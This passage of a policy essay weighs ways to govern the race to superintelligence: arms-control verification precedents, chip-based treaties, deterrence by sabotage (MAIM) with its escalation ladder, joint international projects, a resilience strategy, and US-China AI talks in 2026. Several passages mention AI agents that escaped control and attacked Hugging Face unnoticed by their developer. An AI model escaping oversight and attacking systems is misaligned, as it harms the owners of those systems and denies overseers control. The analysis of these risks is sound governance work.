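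The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that inspectors can check compliance with a ban even when a banned weapon looks like a permitted one. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. The Soviet Union had built both at a factory in Votkinsk, so American inspectors stayed at the factory gate for 13 years, measuring what came out and later X-raying some of it. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied.

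The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. Compliance is also hard to check, because laboratories use the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons, and can regrow a destroyed stock from a single vial. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people nearby. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The case shows how badly an unverified ban can fail, and it is a small real-world example of premise 4, since the Soviet programme killed Soviet citizens.

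A treaty that controls AI chips has a much better chance of working than one that depends on controlling algorithms and trained models. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, while anyone who has one copy of an algorithm or a trained model can make more.

Katzke and Futerman's claim is plausible for a state project modelled on the Manhattan Project, with its own sites, staff and secrecy. But most of the organisations that openly aim at superintelligence today are companies that sell AI to the public. OpenAI's largest training run produced GPT-6 Astra, a commercial product. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, and a chip doing this does almost the same work as one answering a customer. An inspector can therefore see that a project is huge and still not know its purpose.

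A treaty can avoid the question of purpose by limiting size, as the MIRI draft does. The ban then also covers large commercial models, which are closely tied to the economy, so the second half of Katzke and Futerman's claim no longer holds. Negotiators have to choose between a narrow ban that costs little but is hard to check and a broad one that is easier to check but expensive. Katzke and Futerman could reply that the last step to superintelligence will need a concentrated effort unlike ordinary product development. Inspectors could look for that effort if so, but there may be no separate effort to find if developers reach superintelligence by steadily improving their products.

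Another problem with inspections is that an inspector who learns enough to confirm that a data centre complies with the rules may also learn trade secrets or where to aim a cyberattack.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes relying on fear of attack instead of a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. They argue that a state's bid for dominance threatens its rivals whether or not the state keeps control of its AI. Its rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project, and knowing that they would do so should discourage anyone from starting it. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

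The steps of escalation run roughly as follows:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the work, for example by tampering with training data.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or power supply of data centres.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states keep the threat from starting a war by telling each other what would provoke each response, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough to know that no bid for dominance is under way. A state could still compete by using AI to strengthen its economy and even its conventional forces, as long as it did not seek a decisive advantage, which Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly".

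The threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing even if the sabotage might fail. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 12 by racing alone and 10 from joint restraint. Suppose that successful sabotage would leave both sides with 1, as a mutual race does. Racing alone then has a lower expected payoff than joint restraint if sabotage has more than about an 18 per cent chance of success.

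A state might not carry out the threat. In the same game, the state that holds back gets 0 if its rival wins and 1 if sabotage succeeds. If sabotage has an 18 per cent chance of success, attacking raises its expected score by only 0.18, a small gain compared with the risk of retaliation by a nuclear power. The threat is far more credible from a government that regards defeat as a catastrophe. If it scored defeat at −50 instead of 0, attacking would raise its expected score by about 9.2. But such a government also has the strongest reason to attack early, before its rival can move the work to more sites or protect it better.

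Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage delays them but can backfire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. An AI project may recover faster than a nuclear programme if a copy of the model survives elsewhere, although rebuilding a ruined data centre would still take time.

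Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a well-defined technical task, but they call agreeing on thresholds, signalling intentions and watching rival projects "wicked" problems with no clear solution. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM describes the present situation, since a government can hardly avoid crossing a threshold that nobody has set.

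MAIM is better suited to deterring a deliberate bid for power than to preventing an accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far below any level that might have led a foreign government to bomb OpenAI, and OpenAI itself did not know what the agents were doing. If loss of control results from ordinary commercial work, the threat of sabotage may come too late or not apply.

### A joint project

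If states built superintelligence together, none would have to fear that another would get it first. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single secure institution to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits. *A Narrow Path* includes a similar international laboratory in its plan for the years of the moratorium.

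If partners really shared the result equally, enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues would fall to zero, and no partner would have a reason to cut safety to win. Partners could also monitor one another from inside the project, which would verify compliance better than occasional visits. The project would still have to solve alignment, but it could do so without rushing.

A joint project gains time only if AI development outside it is banned, so it needs all the verification that a moratorium needs. It would also give one institution the kind of power that Katzke and Futerman fear in the hands of a single government, and its members might disagree about who should direct it. Each partner's staff would learn the most advanced methods, so if the project broke up near the end, the partners would resume the race much closer to superintelligence than before. Requiring every partner's consent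 for major decisions might prevent one of them from seizing control, but it could also prevent quick action in an emergency.

The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946 and which failed over whether controls or disarmament should come first. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto penalties for cheating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. A joint AI project would face the same dispute, because the leading country would want to keep its advantage until it trusted the controls, and the others would distrust it because of that advantage.

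Hausenloy and colleagues do not try to show that their plan is politically feasible. Its supporters can point to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where rivals have worked together for decades. But CERN is an imperfect precedent, because the case for racing to superintelligence rests on the expectation that its owner could rule the world, and a particle accelerator offers no such power.

### Steps one state can take alone

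A government can regulate its own companies, pay for alignment research and protect models from theft without anyone else's agreement. These steps reduce its own contribution to the danger. The usual objection, that a rival will go ahead regardless, applies much less to safety research, because publishing it can make rivals' systems safer too.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that a race driven by hopes of an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself a serious danger to American security. Under their strategy, which RAND published in April, the United States would make the systems and industries on which its AI depends more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever weapons an adversary's AI produced, rather than try to win the race or slow AI down. The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where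 riding out an attack means surviving it and still being able to respond.

In the models' terms, Rideout makes losing the race less harmful. A government has less reason to rush if it expects to survive a rival's success, and less to gain by winning if it expects the rival to survive. As in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. The United States can also begin Rideout without trusting China or inspecting anything.

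Rideout conflicts with MAIM because deterrence by sabotage works only while data centres remain easy to damage, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to withstand attack. The two proposals borrow from different parts of the Cold War. Missiles hidden in submarines made the superpowers calmer because neither side could gain by striking first. Protecting an AI project would also remove the temptation to strike first, but if the project could bring dominance, protecting it would alarm a rival that had counted on being able to stop it.

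The main objection is that nobody can ride out a decisive advantage. One reply is Fearon's doubt that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. Another is that governments do not know how large the advantage will be, so it makes sense to prepare for the cases in which preparation would help. Rideout does little about the risk that an American system will escape control, although stronger networks would also resist escaped agents like those of July 2026. It could be combined with a moratorium or domestic limits on development, because it makes both less frightening to accept.

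### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have started talking about AI accidents, but they are not negotiating a moratorium, a joint project or agreed rules for sabotage. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who think Washington would also learn from such talks how advanced China is and where it feels vulnerable.

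On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. That may have made agreement easier, but it also excluded the most obvious tool for limiting either country's progress. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

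The White House announced the result on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. Washington calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the talks are about systems beyond human ability. Washington said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", and Beijing said "in November 2026". Otherwise the two accounts agree. The governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promised to limit anything.

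For an AI incident channel between the US and China to work, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Paul Triolo, who also wrote the Cairo Review essay, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. OpenAI needed a week to connect its own agents with the Hugging Face attack, so no government could have warned another sooner. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, there had been no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

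The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent described a somewhat larger purpose on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release. Abraham and colleagues consider a shared view of the danger important, and this exchange could help create one, because governments that use the same tests are more likely to believe the same warning. Neither side would learn from it whether the other was holding back.

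Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi's statement comes closer to the worry about loss of control than Ding Xuexiang's remarks at Davos. But in that account, Xi did not say that the first country to build superintelligence might lose control of it, or propose that anyone slow down.

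Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had also agreed that AI should not take major military action on its own. No written statement from the summit included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account mentioned human control but no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The idea extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. It would reduce the danger of a war started by machine error, but it would not address an AI that had escaped control, because such an AI could act without commanders delegating decisions to it.

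The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, adding that super intelligence "may be too super". He gave no details, and KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls the announcement a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. He has not accepted a slowdown. He has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and he told the same press conference that "Whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar interviewed in that article, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while the United States keeps its lead.

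American chip policy fits Cui's reading. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Washington tightened its controls again shortly before the Shenzhen summit, and the new rules also cover Chinese companies that rent advanced processors in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. The dispute also matters for verification, because the more chips China makes for itself, the less others could infer from a count of its foreign chips about what it can build.

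Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the modest results of September may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, and the Americans want to stay ahead. The Cold War gives some reason for both hope and patience, since Washington and Moscow agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests within weeks of setting up their hotline in June 1963, but took until 1972 to limit their long-range missiles.

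It is unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November. The US and Chinese militaries did meet twice that month to discuss crises and unsafe encounters, and a senior Pentagon official said in early December that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year.
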